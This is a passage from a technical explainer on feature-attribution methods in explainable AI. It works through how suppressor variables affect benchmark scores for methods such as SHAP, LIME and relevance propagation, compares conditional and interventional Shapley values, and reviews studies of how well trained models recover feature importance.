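Wilming and colleagues added PREC90 because a classifier need not use every informative pixel. Suppose a classifier relies on only a quarter of them, and a method marks exactly those pixels and gives all others a score of zero. This map contains no mistakes and its PREC90 is 100%, but its AUROC is only 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, because the other three quarters of the informative pixels tie with the uninformative ones.

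Some methods give one map for the whole classifier, and others give one for each image. To compare them, Wilming and colleagues average the absolute values of the single-image maps over the test images, and they also score the single-image maps separately. Averaging can change the scores considerably. For one input in the running example, relevance propagation assigned feature 2 more than the entire output, but the absolute scores averaged over all inputs are 0.79 for feature 1 and 0.40 for feature 2.

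### Results

Most of the methods are those from the exact calculations. Permutation importance has two versions, which measure the rise in the number of misclassified images and the rise in the classifier's loss. The main addition is Anchors, which looks for a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction stable when the others vary.

When the images contained no signal, no method did significantly better than chance, as expected. As the signal grew stronger, the methods differed more in performance. The table shows the scores over all 100 datasets and the heat maps for one randomly chosen dataset.

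| Method | Score at higher signal strengths | Treatment of the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern, PatternNet | Close to perfect | Ignore the right half and find both signal blobs |
| FIRM, PatternAttribution | Close to perfect | Find the lower left, but the upper left is faint |
| Correlation with the label | Somewhat lower and more variable | Finds the lower left, but the upper left is faint |
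| SHAP | Moderate | Highlights the upper right |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate | Highlights the upper right about as much as the upper left |
| Relevance propagation | Moderate | Highlights the upper right more than the lower left |
| LIME | AUROC around 0.6 | Highlights the upper right about as much as the upper left |
| Permutation importance | AUROC around 0.6 | Highlights the upper right more than the lower left |
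| Anchors | Poor | Highlights the upper right about as much as the upper left |

Permutation importance and relevance propagation rated the distractor-only corner well above the signal-only corner. A user who trusted these maps would look for the class difference where there is none and pay little attention to where it is easiest to see. Wilming and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly show how the classifier extracts the signal, not where the signal is. The size of the distractor probably contributes to these ratings. At the highest signal strength, its variance is 33 times the signal's, so pixels that contain it vary a lot. Relevance propagation multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, and shuffling a pixel, as permutation importance does, disrupts the classifier more when the pixel's values differ widely from image to image.

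An AUROC of 0.6 does not show that a method tends to mark suppressors. The map in the earlier example, which marked a quarter of the informative pixels and no others, would score about the same. Permutation importance and Anchors produced the sparsest maps, which AUROC penalises, but sparsity only partly explains their low scores. On PREC90, which penalises sparse maps less, the gap between these methods and the others was smaller, but the ranking was similar. The few pixels that the two methods marked also included uninformative ones.

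Each pixel's correlation with the label did slightly worse than the activation pattern. Wilming and colleagues attribute this to the upper-left corner, where the distractor increases the pixels' standard deviations. Correlation, unlike covariance, divides by the standard deviation, so the distractor weakens it there. This can't be the whole reason, because FIRM divides by the same standard deviations and still ended up in the top group. FIRM differs from the correlation only in using the classifier's output instead of the label.

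Some error is unavoidable even for the best methods. With 800 training images, an uninformative pixel typically has a chance correlation of about 0.035 with the label, positive or negative. All the upper-right pixels share one distractor, so a chance correlation between the distractor and the label affects the whole blob. At the lowest signal strengths, these chance correlations can be hard to tell from the real signal.

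### A harder version

In a supplementary experiment, Wilming and colleagues removed the lower-left blob from the signal. This left 8 informative pixels, all containing the distractor, and 56 uninformative ones. In the main experiment, a classifier could get some of the signal from pixels without the distractor, but here it had to subtract the distractor to do well, which made the upper-right corner more important.

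The methods that had highlighted uninformative pixels did so even more. PREC90 fell noticeably, and AUROC fell less.

PREC90 fell partly because precision depends on how many informative pixels there are to find. Suppose a method places three quarters of the informative pixels and a tenth of the uninformative ones above the threshold. If 16 of the 64 pixels are informative, its precision is 71%. If only 8 are informative, its precision is 52%, although the method is just as good at telling the two kinds apart. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of informative pixels in this way, so its smaller decline is probably the better guide to how much harder the task became.

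### Are the winners calculating the answer key?

The benchmark counts a pixel as important if its mean differs between classes. For these images, this is the same as having a non-zero covariance with the label. A good classifier's activation pattern is nearly proportional to that covariance, so the pattern is close to a direct estimate of the ground truth. FIRM and PatternNet are variations on the same calculation.

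Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that, for linear data, the covariance between the pixels and the target is enough to get the best possible score on their measures. A method that analysed only the images and labels would get the same score however well the classifier worked. Correlation with the label is such a method, and it scored close to the top group. So a high score is evidence that a method can find the pixels associated with the class, but not that it explains what the classifier does.

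*Explainable AI needs formalization* in effect replies that relating the model to one feature at a time is a strength of the activation pattern, because it avoids misinterpretations caused by correlated features. Haufe and colleagues also say that benchmarks can only partially validate methods, but are very useful for finding failures and ruling out methods by counterexample.

This is a good defence of the negative results. Relevance propagation highlighted a corner that contains no information about the class, and that finding holds regardless of how the winning methods work. The defence is weaker for the positive results, because the activation pattern did well in a setting where looking at pixels one at a time is known to be enough, which won't be true of every task.

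Martin and Haufe illustrate the limitation with a target that is the product of two independent coin flips. Their formula uses coins with the values 0 and 1, for which each coin does carry some information, since the product must be 0 whenever either coin is 0. But with the values −1 and +1, the example works as intended. Each coin alone is then independent of the target, while the two together determine it. If two pixels encoded the class in this way, every method in the top group would have reason to ignore both of them. The 64-pixel images contain no such combinations. (A later benchmark with larger images and non-linear tasks does.)

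### One answer for every image

The benchmark compares each image's map with the same ground truth. Wilming and colleagues justify this by noting that the relationship between pixels and class never changes, so they expect the maps to recover the same pattern on average.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best on single images, followed by the gradient of the network. This result is less impressive because all three methods give essentially one map for the whole dataset, apart from any differences between the network's two output neurons. For a linear neuron, Kindermans and colleagues multiply the output by a fixed set of numbers (the pattern, or the pattern times the weights), so the maps for two images differ only by a scale factor. This factor doesn't affect the scores, which depend only on the ranking of the absolute values. The gradient of a linear classifier is also the same for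 every image.

Wilming and colleagues noticed that the heat maps PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced for single images closely matched the average maps but hardly resembled the images they were supposed to explain. They suspected that the overall statistics of the training data dominate these methods and recommended further investigation.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the user wants to know. The class shifts each informative pixel by the same amount in every image, apart from the sign, so a fixed map correctly shows where the class appears. But it can't explain why one image got an unusually low output or ended up in the wrong class. In the running example, the output of 0.59 consists of 0.70 from the class and −0.11 from noise that the classifier couldn't remove. A user who asks why the output isn't higher needs to know about the −0.11, but the benchmark gives a method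 no credit for finding it.

Relevance propagation responds to the individual image, but its maps include the noise in that image, which lowers its score. The benchmark thus gives higher scores to methods that ignore the individual image than to methods that describe it imperfectly. According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, there are effective remedies for suppressors in linear models, but progress in extending them to explanations of single inputs has been limited.

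### How much depends on the settings

SHAP's moderate score applies to only one version of the method. For linear models, the software can fill in missing features in two ways. Its documentation lists "interventional" as the default, which treats the features as independent. Because the pixels here average about zero, this default would give each pixel a score of roughly its weight times its value, as in the basic rule of relevance propagation.

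Wilming and colleagues chose the other option, "correlation_dependent". As SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* explains, this option assumes that the features follow a multivariate Gaussian and calculates the expected output given the known features. The assumption suits the benchmark well, because the pixels within each class are exactly Gaussian. Even under these favourable conditions, the average SHAP map highlighted the distractor-only corner, despite the claim in SHAP's documentation that accounting for correlations will "prevent any problems arising from collinearity". On the one image that Wilming and colleagues examined closely, however, SHAP left the right half blank. Someone who used the default could get different results, so the benchmark doesn't show how well SHAP works as most people run it.

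LIME's low score is also unexpected, because in theory LIME and the gradient rank the pixels of a linear classifier in nearly the same way. The gradient came third on single images, while LIME was not among the leaders. The two methods explained different classifiers with nearly the same weights, so much of the gap must come from how LIME was run. LIME estimates its coefficients from a limited number of random samples, and Wilming and colleagues used a setting that selects the pixels with the highest weights, which may have discarded some informative ones. Some of the apparent differences between methods may therefore be due to software settings.

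The scores also depend on the strength of the distractor, which makes up about half of the total variance at every signal strength. The experiment varies the signal but not the balance between the distractor and the rest of the noise, so it can't show how strong the distractor has to be before a method fails. With a weaker distractor, a classifier would have less to subtract, and the methods that highlight the upper right might have scored better.

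Wilming and colleagues say that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors distort explanations in practice, and that the effect may vary considerably between fields. They recommend that anyone who wants to rely on an attribution method first run simulations with a known ground truth and realistic data from their own field. A neuroscientist, for instance, could add an artificial signal to real brain recordings and check whether the method finds it among the natural noise.

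## What do Gaussian data show about Shapley values?

SHAP can fill in missing features in two ways, and the image benchmark tested only one. With two features, a few lines of arithmetic give the exact Shapley values either way. Both ways assign a nonzero value to the suppressor, and one can also assign a nonzero value to a feature that the model doesn't use.

### The formula for two features

A Shapley value starts from a value function *v*(*S*), here the expected output when only the features in *S* are known, minus the average output. With no features known, *v* is 0. With both known, it is the actual output minus the average. The features can be added in two orders, and each order counts for half:

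value of feature 1 = ½ *v*({1}) + ½ [*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2})]

value of feature 2 = ½ *v*({2}) + ½ [*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({1})]

The two values always add up to *v*({1, 2}). The Shapley shares of explained variance came from the same formula with a different *v*.

The formula does not specify *v*({1}) or *v*({2}). A trained model needs all its inputs, so the user has to decide what to put in place of the missing one.

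### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Interventional (also called marginal) Shapley values draw the missing feature from its overall distribution, regardless of the known feature's value, so *v*({1}) is the height of feature 1's partial dependence plot. Conditional (also called observational) Shapley values draw it only from cases with the same known value, which makes *v*({1}) the height of the M-plot. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but their software approximated it with the interventional one, which is much easier to calculate.

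The conditional version is difficult because it needs the distribution of every possible set of missing features given every possible set of known ones. For a Gaussian, two formulas cover all of these cases. If *M* stands for the missing features and *K* for the known ones, then

mean of the missing features = *μ*_M + Σ_MK Σ_KK⁻¹ (*x*_K − *μ*_K)

covariance of the missing features = Σ_MM − Σ_MK Σ_KK⁻¹ Σ_KM

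Here *μ* is the list of means, and Σ_MK is the block of the covariance matrix that holds the covariances between the missing and known features. When age is known and blood pressure is missing, these formulas become the ones in the introduction, which gave a healthy 70-year-old an expected pressure of 137 with a variance of 22.5.

For a linear model, the average output depends only on the mean, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For a non-linear model, the average output can be estimated by drawing samples from the Gaussian with this mean and covariance and averaging the model's outputs.

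Chen and colleagues used the first formula to speed up the calculation for linear models. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, and each subset requires inverting a matrix. But the inversions depend only on the covariance matrix, so a computer can do them once and reuse the results for any number of inputs, with a few multiplications for each. With 1,000 genes there are still too many subsets, so they used a random sample, and the calculation took six hours on a laptop.

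The model *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ illustrates how correlation affects Shapley values. Each feature is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent, the conditional and interventional values are both 1, 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional values become 1, 2.4 and 2.6, while the interventional values stay the same. The conditional values of features 2 and 3 move closer together as their correlation increases, and are equal at a correlation of 1.

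### The running example

Suppose both features have the value 1. The best classifier then outputs 0.703 − 0.711 = −0.008, so this point lies almost exactly on the decision boundary. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for both versions.

Each feature has a mean of zero, so the interventional values are *v*({1}) = 0.703 and *v*({2}) = −0.711. In a linear model, a feature adds the same amount in either order, so these are also the Shapley values. Each equals the feature's weight times its value, which is also the result of integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

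For the conditional values, each feature is informative about the other:

- If only feature 2 is known, feature 1 averages 1.012 because of the shared noise. The two contributions cancel, so *v*({2}) = 0.
- If only feature 1 is known, the class is +1 with a probability of 92%, and its expected value is 0.848. The expected noise in feature 1 is therefore 0.152, which implies an expected value of 0.096 for feature 2. So *v*({1}) = 0.703 − 0.711 × 0.096 = 0.635.

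The Shapley values are then

feature 1: ½ × 0.635 + ½ × (−0.008 − 0) = 0.313

feature 2: ½ × 0 + ½ × (−0.008 − 0.635) = −0.322

M-plots gave feature 2 an attribution of zero because they condition on that feature alone. The conditional Shapley value also includes the change in expected output when feature 2 is added after feature 1. A value of 1 for feature 1 alone suggests class +1, but if feature 2 is also 1, shared noise explains feature 1's high value. The expected output then falls from 0.635 to −0.008, and half of this fall is attributed to feature 2. More accurate estimates of the conditional distribution can't remove this attribution, because the calculation above is already exact.

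The features are Gaussian within each class but not overall, so the calculation had to weigh the two classes. Treating the whole dataset as a single Gaussian, as SHAP's option for correlated features does, gives 0.247 and −0.256 instead. This approach overestimates how much of feature 1's value is noise.

The earlier input, (−0.23, −1.06), had an output of 0.59. Its interventional Shapley values are −0.16 for feature 1 and 0.75 for feature 2, and its conditional values are 0.20 and 0.39. With conditional values, feature 1 no longer counts against the correct class, but feature 2 still gets two thirds of the credit.

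Conditional values can change with the data even when the classifier's weights don't. In the dataset where the features are separate pieces of evidence, the best classifier has the same weights, so the interventional values for (1, 1) are again 0.703 and −0.711. But the conditional values are 1.193 and −1.202. They are larger in magnitude because a high value of feature 1 suggests class +1, where feature 2 tends to be low, and a low feature 2 would raise the output further. Still, someone who sees only a negative score for feature 2 can't tell whether the feature is a suppressor or real evidence for class −1.

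### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Conditional values also have the opposite problem. Consider a model that uses only feature 1, *f* = *βx*₁, and two Gaussian features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation *ρ*. If only feature 2 is known, the expected value of feature 1 is *ρx*₂, so

*v*({1}) = *βx*₁, *v*({2}) = *βρx*₂, *v*({1, 2}) = *βx*₁

The conditional value of feature 2 is therefore ½*βρx*₂, even though changing feature 2 never changes the output. Its interventional value is zero.

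Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the same point with two binary features that are always equal. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average, and conditional Shapley values give each feature ¼.

In the suppressor dataset, conditional Shapley values can give more than half of the credit to a feature the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier uses only feature 1, with weights 1 and 0, and the input is again (1, 1). Then *v*({1}) = 1, *v*({2}) = 1.012 and *v*({1, 2}) = 1, so the conditional values are 0.494 for feature 1 and 0.506 for feature 2. Neither side in the dispute over relevance would call this correct, because feature 2 is also independent of the class.

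| Dataset | Weights | Input | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | 0.703, −0.711 | (1, 1) | 0.703, −0.711 | 0.313, −0.322 |
| Suppressor | 0.703, −0.711 | (−0.23, −1.06) | −0.16, 0.75 | 0.20, 0.39 |
| Separate evidence | 0.703, −0.711 | (1, 1) | 0.703, −0.711 | 1.193, −1.202 |
| Suppressor | 1, 0 | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0.494, 0.506 |

### A variant that gives the suppressor zero

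Wilming and colleagues found one Shapley variant that gives the suppressor no credit. It divides up *R*² instead of a single output. In a linear regression on standardised features, *R*² is a sum with one term per feature:

*R*² = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂

where *w* is a feature's weight and *r* its correlation with the target. To value a subset of features, one keeps the weights of the full model and adds up only the terms in the subset. Each feature then contributes its own term in any order, so its Shapley value is *w* × *r*. A suppressor has *r* = 0 and gets nothing, however large its weight.

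The result depends on reusing the same model. The original version of this method fits a new regression for each subset, and then the suppressor does get credit. In the running example, reusing the model gives 0.776 and 0, while refitting gives 0.666 and 0.110, the Shapley shares from the earlier table. (The formulas in the paper use the classifier's unit-length weights, which are not regression weights. They give feature 2 a value of −0.111 after refitting, which can't be right, because an extra feature never lowers the *R*² of a refitted regression.)

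Martin and Haufe later remarked that the zero holds only for this example and for one particular approximation of the Shapley value. They are right about the approximation, but the zero holds beyond this example, since *w* × *r* is zero in any linear model for any feature uncorrelated with the target.

But this variant can be misleading in other cases. Suppose that in the running example the class also shifts feature 2 slightly, with *a* = (1, 0.3). Feature 2 alone then explains 15% of the variance, and adding it to feature 1 raises *R*² from 0.556 to 0.651. Its weight is still negative, though, because it mostly cancels noise. The variant therefore gives it a value of −0.19, which wrongly suggests that it makes the prediction worse.

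### Choosing between the two versions

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is right in principle. They distinguish a patient's real features from the numbers someone enters into the algorithm. In the real world, a disease may cause the symptoms, but the algorithm's inputs always cause its output. We can therefore find out what one input does by setting it and leaving the others alone. The others keep their usual distribution, including their correlations with one another, and the interventional rule averages over that distribution.

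On this view, SHAP's approximation was already correct, and researchers who tried to improve it with better conditional estimates were making it worse. The usual objection, which Chen and colleagues also mention, is that the interventional rule evaluates the model on combinations of values that can't occur. The same objection applies to partial dependence plots.

Janzing and colleagues also tested their view on simulated data. They drew three Gaussian features with a random covariance matrix and a linear model with random coefficients, one of them fixed at zero. In each of 1,000 runs, they compared both kinds of Shapley value with a reference value, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. They repeated this with ten features, three of them unused, and with real data from smartphone motion sensors. The interventional values were much closer to the reference, especially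 for the unused features.

However, the reference answer for a linear model is the interventional Shapley value. Errors in the interventional values could therefore come only from sampling, while the conditional values would have been marked wrong even if the software had calculated them perfectly. The experiment shows how far apart the two versions can be, but it can't show which one is better.

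Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Their loan experiment favoured interventional values and their gene experiment favoured conditional ones. In a third example, they used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional values gave BMI no credit. Conditional values gave it some, and the other features got less than when BMI was left out of the explanation. So a feature's conditional value depends partly on which unused features the analyst includes in the explanation.

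Chen and colleagues suggest that if a company removes a sensitive attribute from its model, the attribute's conditional Shapley value could show whether the remaining features still reveal it. They note that simply checking correlations would also work.

In the running example, checking correlations works better. Suppose feature 2 is the sensitive attribute. If the classifier uses only feature 1, its output depends on the attribute through the shared noise, and the conditional value of 0.506 correctly signals this. The best classifier's output is independent of the attribute, but the conditional value is still −0.322, which is a false alarm. The covariance between the attribute and the output is 0.506 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it correctly distinguishes the two cases.

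### Using exact values to grade estimators

Analysts who choose conditional Shapley values still have to estimate them, and they can't check how accurate the estimates are on real data. They can on Gaussian data, because the true conditional distributions are known.

In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) generated eight Gaussian features. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and more distant ones were less correlated. They trained models on 1,000 examples and explained the predictions for 250 others. The models ranged from linear regression to nonlinear models with interactions between features. For each model, they calculated nearly exact Shapley values by sampling from the true distributions, then measured each estimation method's average error against these values.

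The methods differ in how they handle missing features. The simplest fills them in while ignoring correlations between features. Others use similar training examples, fit a standard distribution such as a Gaussian, or train a generative model to produce plausible values. Regression methods predict the model's output directly from the known features, without filling in the missing ones.

When the features were correlated, the methods that fitted a Gaussian or a similar distribution were usually the most accurate. Fitting a separate linear regression for each subset of features was even more accurate for the linear model, but it did poorly when the model contained interactions. Assuming the features were independent worked well when they were uncorrelated, but it was among the least accurate approaches for the linear model when they were correlated.

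The Gaussian methods unsurprisingly succeed on Gaussian data. Olsen and colleagues recommend them only when the analyst knows the distribution almost exactly. Otherwise, they suggest a generative model or a regression of the same form as the model being explained.

The methods can also differ in speed. For one of the models with interactions, the Gaussian method took about 37 minutes of computing time to produce 250 explanations. The best regression method trained in under two minutes and then produced all 250 in half a second.

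The method that ignores correlations calculates interventional values. Janzing and colleagues used these values as the correct answers, whereas Olsen and colleagues count them as errors. Both tests validly check whether software calculates what it is supposed to. But an estimator with no error in the test by Olsen and colleagues would still assign the suppressor a value of −0.322.

### How reliable are the confidence intervals?

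In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) used exact values to test confidence intervals for a global score that measures how much of the variance in a model's output each feature accounts for.

One of the simulations uses the model 2*x*₁ + *x*₃. Each feature has a variance of 1, and feature 2, which the model doesn't use, has a correlation of 0.8 with feature 1. The term 2*x*₁ has a variance of 4. Feature 2 alone explains 0.8² × 4 = 2.56 of that, but it explains nothing more once feature 1 is known. Feature 2 comes before feature 1 in half of the orders in which features can be added, so its conditional importance is half of 2.56, or 1.28. That leaves 2.72 for feature 1. The interventional version gives 4 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2.

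Gnasso repeated the simulation 60 times with 500 examples each. The unused feature was significant in every repetition under the conditional method and in 5% of them under the interventional method, about the rate expected by chance. Gnasso doesn't treat either result as a mistake, because the two methods measure different things. But a reader who takes "significant" to mean that the model uses the feature would be wrong in all 60 repetitions under the conditional method.

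The intervals were less reliable. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. With independent features, the intervals did so in 91% to 96% of repetitions. With a correlation of 0.8, they did so in only 77% for feature 1 and 70% for feature 2. In a similar simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the figures were 73% and 68%. Using sixty repetitions leaves a few percentage points of uncertainty, which is not enough to explain the shortfall from 95%.

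According to Gnasso, more data make the estimates accurate, but the formula for their uncertainty still gives too low a value when two features are nearly identical. Gnasso recommends giving such features a joint score or estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

All these simulations used a method that assumes Gaussian-style dependence, and the data met that assumption. In another simulation, two features were more closely related at low values than at high ones, which the method couldn't represent. The intervals in that simulation contained the true value in 80% of repetitions for one feature and 88% for the other. Correlated features in real datasets could cause both problems at once.

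### Setting the other features by hand

Martin and Haufe trace the suppressor's credit to the way Shapley values use the other features as context. In their diabetes example, 15% of patients have the disease. Breakfast contains 60 grams of carbohydrates on average, with a standard deviation of 25, and the glucose reading has noise with a standard deviation of 10. The average reading is 109 for healthy patients and 149 for diabetic ones.

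A reading of 129 is exactly halfway, so by itself it leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%. If the patient ate only 10 grams, the probability rises to 99.8%, because such a small breakfast can't explain the reading. If the patient ate 110 grams, it falls almost to zero.

The ordinary Shapley values for the patient who ate 10 grams are

breakfast: ½ × 0 + ½ × (0.998 − 0.15) = 0.424

glucose: ½ × 0 + ½ × (0.998 − 0.15) = 0.424

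For the patient who ate 110 grams, both values are −0.075.

Martin and Haufe's alternative, causal-context Shapley values (cc-Shapley), replaces each step of the average with

expected target given feature *j* and do(*S*) − expected target given do(*S*)

where do(*S*) means that someone sets the features in *S* by hand instead of observing them. Feature *j* itself is still observed.

The context for breakfast is glucose. If someone sets the glucose level to 129, the probability of diabetes stays at 15% whatever the patient ate, so the value for breakfast is 0. The context for glucose is breakfast. Nothing else influences breakfast, so setting it has the same effect on the calculation as observing it, and glucose keeps its value of 0.424. Knowing about breakfast still helps to interpret the glucose reading, but only the value for glucose reflects this.

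Martin and Haufe prove that their values are always zero for a feature with no open causal connection to the target. These values also do better than looking at one feature at a time, because they can credit features that matter only in combination.

Ordinary Shapley values can also mislead about a real cause, as their simulation of diabetes shows. In it, a higher BMI increases the risk of diabetes, and both a higher BMI and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar. The ordinary Shapley values for BMI were mostly negative for people with a high BMI, as if being overweight protected them. This is because, among people with the same blood sugar levels, those with a high BMI are less likely to have diabetes, since their BMI partly explains those levels. The cc-Shapley values for a high BMI were positive.

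Martin and Haufe also tried other causal versions of the Shapley value on the breakfast example. One called do-Shapley, which also sets feature *j* by hand, gives zero to both breakfast and glucose because neither causes diabetes. A version by Heskes and colleagues measures effects on the model's output instead of the disease, and again gives large breakfasts a negative score. Of these versions, only a modified form of the asymmetric Shapley values by Frye and colleagues gives zero to breakfast and credit to glucose. It counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so breakfast always comes before glucose. But it treats indirect links inconsistently, because it credits a feature that influences the disease only through a second feature but not one that the disease influences only through a second feature.

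The cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the prediction. For the patient who ate 10 grams, they total 0.424, only half of the rise from 15% to 99.8%. In the running example with the input (1, 1), feature 1 gets 0.403 and feature 2 gets 0, on a scale where the classes are +1 and −1. The probability of class +1 is only 48%, but a reader would assume from these scores that the prediction leans towards that class. Feature 2 makes the case so uncertain, even though its score is zero. Martin and Haufe define their values for the target itself, not for a particular model, so the values suit a scientist who wants to learn about the disease better than an engineer who wants to know why the model gave a certain output.

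The calculation also requires a causal diagram, and Martin and Haufe assume that it omits no hidden common causes. In a test with 3,000 randomly generated linear systems, they used an algorithm to infer the diagram from the data. When the context feature was mainly a collider, setting it by hand left the importance of the other feature unchanged, as it should. But the algorithm requires non-Gaussian noise, so it could not have found the diagram from the Gaussian data used in the rest of these tests, and someone would have had to supply it.

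Even with a diagram, the method is slow because it requires two new models for each pairing of a feature with a subset of the others. It also assumes that each feature means the same thing in every example. This is true of glucose, but a pixel may show a lung in one scan and a rib in the next.

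## Does the known answer still hold for a trained model?

The exact results so far mostly describe the best classifier, whose weights come from a formula. In practice, people want to explain a trained model, which may have learned something else.

Suppose a researcher fits a regression to the running example with a penalty on large weights, a common precaution against overfitting. A penalty equivalent to adding 0.25 to each feature's variance changes the unit-length weights from 0.703 and −0.711 to 0.829 and −0.559. Accuracy falls only from 96.9% to 95.6%, but the model now subtracts too little of the shared noise, so feature 2's score in the activation pattern is 12% of feature 1's instead of zero. That score is correct for this model, whose output does covary with feature 2, but a benchmark with zero as its known answer would count it as an error of the method.

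A score can also be wrong by chance. Without the penalty, the activation pattern of a least-squares fit is each feature's sample covariance with the label. With 100 examples, this covariance is typically off by 0.07 for feature 2, compared with a true value of 1 for feature 1.

The gap can be much larger when features duplicate each other. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of labels that depend only on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model could rely on C and D and still be very accurate. A method that correctly gave C and D the highest scores for that model would then fail a test that uses A and B as the correct answer.

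### Two kinds of error

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen split the total error of an importance score into two parts:

true importance − estimated score = (true importance − model's importance) + (model's importance − estimated score)

The first part, the model error, is the difference between a feature's importance in the population and its importance for the fitted models, measured with unlimited test data. It includes the effects of a small training set and the limits of the learning method, such as a linear model's inability to represent a curve. The second part, the estimation error, comes from using a limited test set and from numerical approximations.

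In the running example, the true conditional importance of feature 2 is 0.221. Fitting the penalised regression once with feature 2 and once without it gives a difference in prediction error of 0.163, even with unlimited test data. If a small test set gives 0.150, that estimate is 0.071 too low, of which 0.058 is model error and 0.013 is estimation error.

This calculation assumes that the score and the true answer measure the same thing. Comparing a standalone score with a conditional target would add a discrepancy that better training or more data could not remove.

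### Six learning methods on Gaussian data

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how well trained models recover the true importance of Gaussian features. Each feature has a variance of 1 and one of four roles:

- A signal feature appears in the formula for the target.
- A redundant feature forms a pair with a signal feature, and the formula uses the average of the two.
- A proxy is correlated with a signal feature but does not appear in the formula.
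- A null feature is independent of everything else.

The 10-feature setting has two signal features, one redundant feature, one proxy and six null features, and the 50-feature setting has five times as many of each. No feature is a suppressor, so the study doesn't test whether trained models learn to cancel noise.

The target is a number, and random noise makes up a fifth of its variance. The rest comes from one of four formulas: a plain sum, a sum that counts only positive values, a mixture of curves such as squares and sines, or a sum of products of two features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen combined these formulas with training sets of 200 or 1,000 examples, 10 or 50 features, and correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs of features. They generated 50 datasets for each of the 48 resulting scenarios.

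They compared six learning methods. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 are tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that take a table of labelled examples as input and make predictions without further training. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost build many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The elastic net is a linear regression that penalizes large weights.

For each definition of importance, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used an estimator designed to measure it:

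| Target | Estimator | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone importance | Marginal refitting | Fits a model to one feature and compares it with a constant prediction |
| Conditional importance | LOCO (leave one covariate out) | Refits the model without the feature and measures the rise in error |
| Shapley share | SAGE | Keeps the full model, fills in missing features from their conditional distribution, and averages over orders of adding features |

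If the fitted models' predictions approach the best possible ones, each estimator approaches its target. Comparing each estimator with its own target matters most for proxies. In the plain sum, a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with its signal feature should get 81% of that feature's score from marginal refitting and zero from LOCO.

One measure of success is the share of truly important features that are among the top-scoring ones. The number of top-scoring features selected equals the number with true importance above zero, which is assumed to be known. The table shows the average share. The Shapley column covers only the scenarios with 10 features, because SAGE was too slow for 50.

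| Learning method | Standalone, plain sum | Standalone, curves | Conditional, plain sum | Conditional, products | Shapley, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 99% | 94% | 98% | 82% | 91% |
| TabICLv2 | 98% | 91% | 99% | 82% | 91% |
| XGBoost | 88% | 77% | 94% | 79% | 90% |
| LightGBM | 92% | 83% | 95% | 81% | 90% |
| CatBoost | 93% | 85% | 95% | 83% | 91% |
| Elastic net | 100% | 55% | 100% | 37% | 49% |

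The elastic net did best on targets that fit its linear form and worst on those that didn't. When the target depended on products of features, it did slightly worse than always predicting the average, with an excess error of 0.808 of the target's variance compared with 0.8. In 44% of these datasets, all of its LOCO scores were zero, so no attribution method could have found the true features by studying the model.

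The foundation models had the clearest advantage in standalone importance. Their errors in the relative sizes of the scores were also smaller, at 0.014 and 0.019 for the curves, compared with 0.053 to 0.098 for the tree methods. For conditional importance, they ranked the features better than the tree methods did in all four formulas. With products, their average rank correlations with the truth were 0.73 and 0.75, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for the tree methods. For Shapley shares, the two groups performed about equally well.

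Models that predicted better did not always give better importance scores. With products, TabPFN-3 had an excess error of 0.22 and CatBoost 0.40, but CatBoost found slightly more of the conditionally important features. The foundation models trailed the tree methods most with products, 1,000 examples, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9. In that setting, TabPFN-3 found 67% of the important features and TabICLv2 57%, while the tree methods averaged 75%.

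### How reused settings affected the comparison

Part of the foundation models' advantage may come from how the tree methods were tuned. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned each tree method's settings, including the number of trees, using all the features. To save computing time, they reused these settings when they refitted the model with fewer features. A number of trees that suits 50 features can be far too many for one feature, and the extra trees then fit random noise. The foundation models had no tuned settings to reuse.

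In the formula with products, no feature predicts anything on its own, so every standalone score should be zero. For XGBoost, however, the absolute values of the scores added up to 6.5 times the target's variance, or about a fifth of the variance per feature. The totals were 0.07 times the variance for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 times for TabICLv2. A feature's score is negative when a model trained on that feature alone overfits and predicts worse than a constant.

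Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that tuning separately for each set of features could change the results for both standalone and conditional importance. They compared particular procedures, so their results do not establish which type of model recovers importance best.

The experiments also did not measure model error and estimation error separately. For the plain sum, all six learning methods had nearly the same error in the sizes of their Shapley shares, between 0.044 and 0.047, although their prediction errors differed several-fold. Most of that error therefore probably came from estimation with SAGE, which used only 128 test examples and a limited number of random orders. For conditional importance, where each test used 2,000 examples, the errors ranged from 0.009 for the elastic net to 0.025 for XGBoost and were generally lower for models that predicted better.

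### Benchmarks that take the answer from the data

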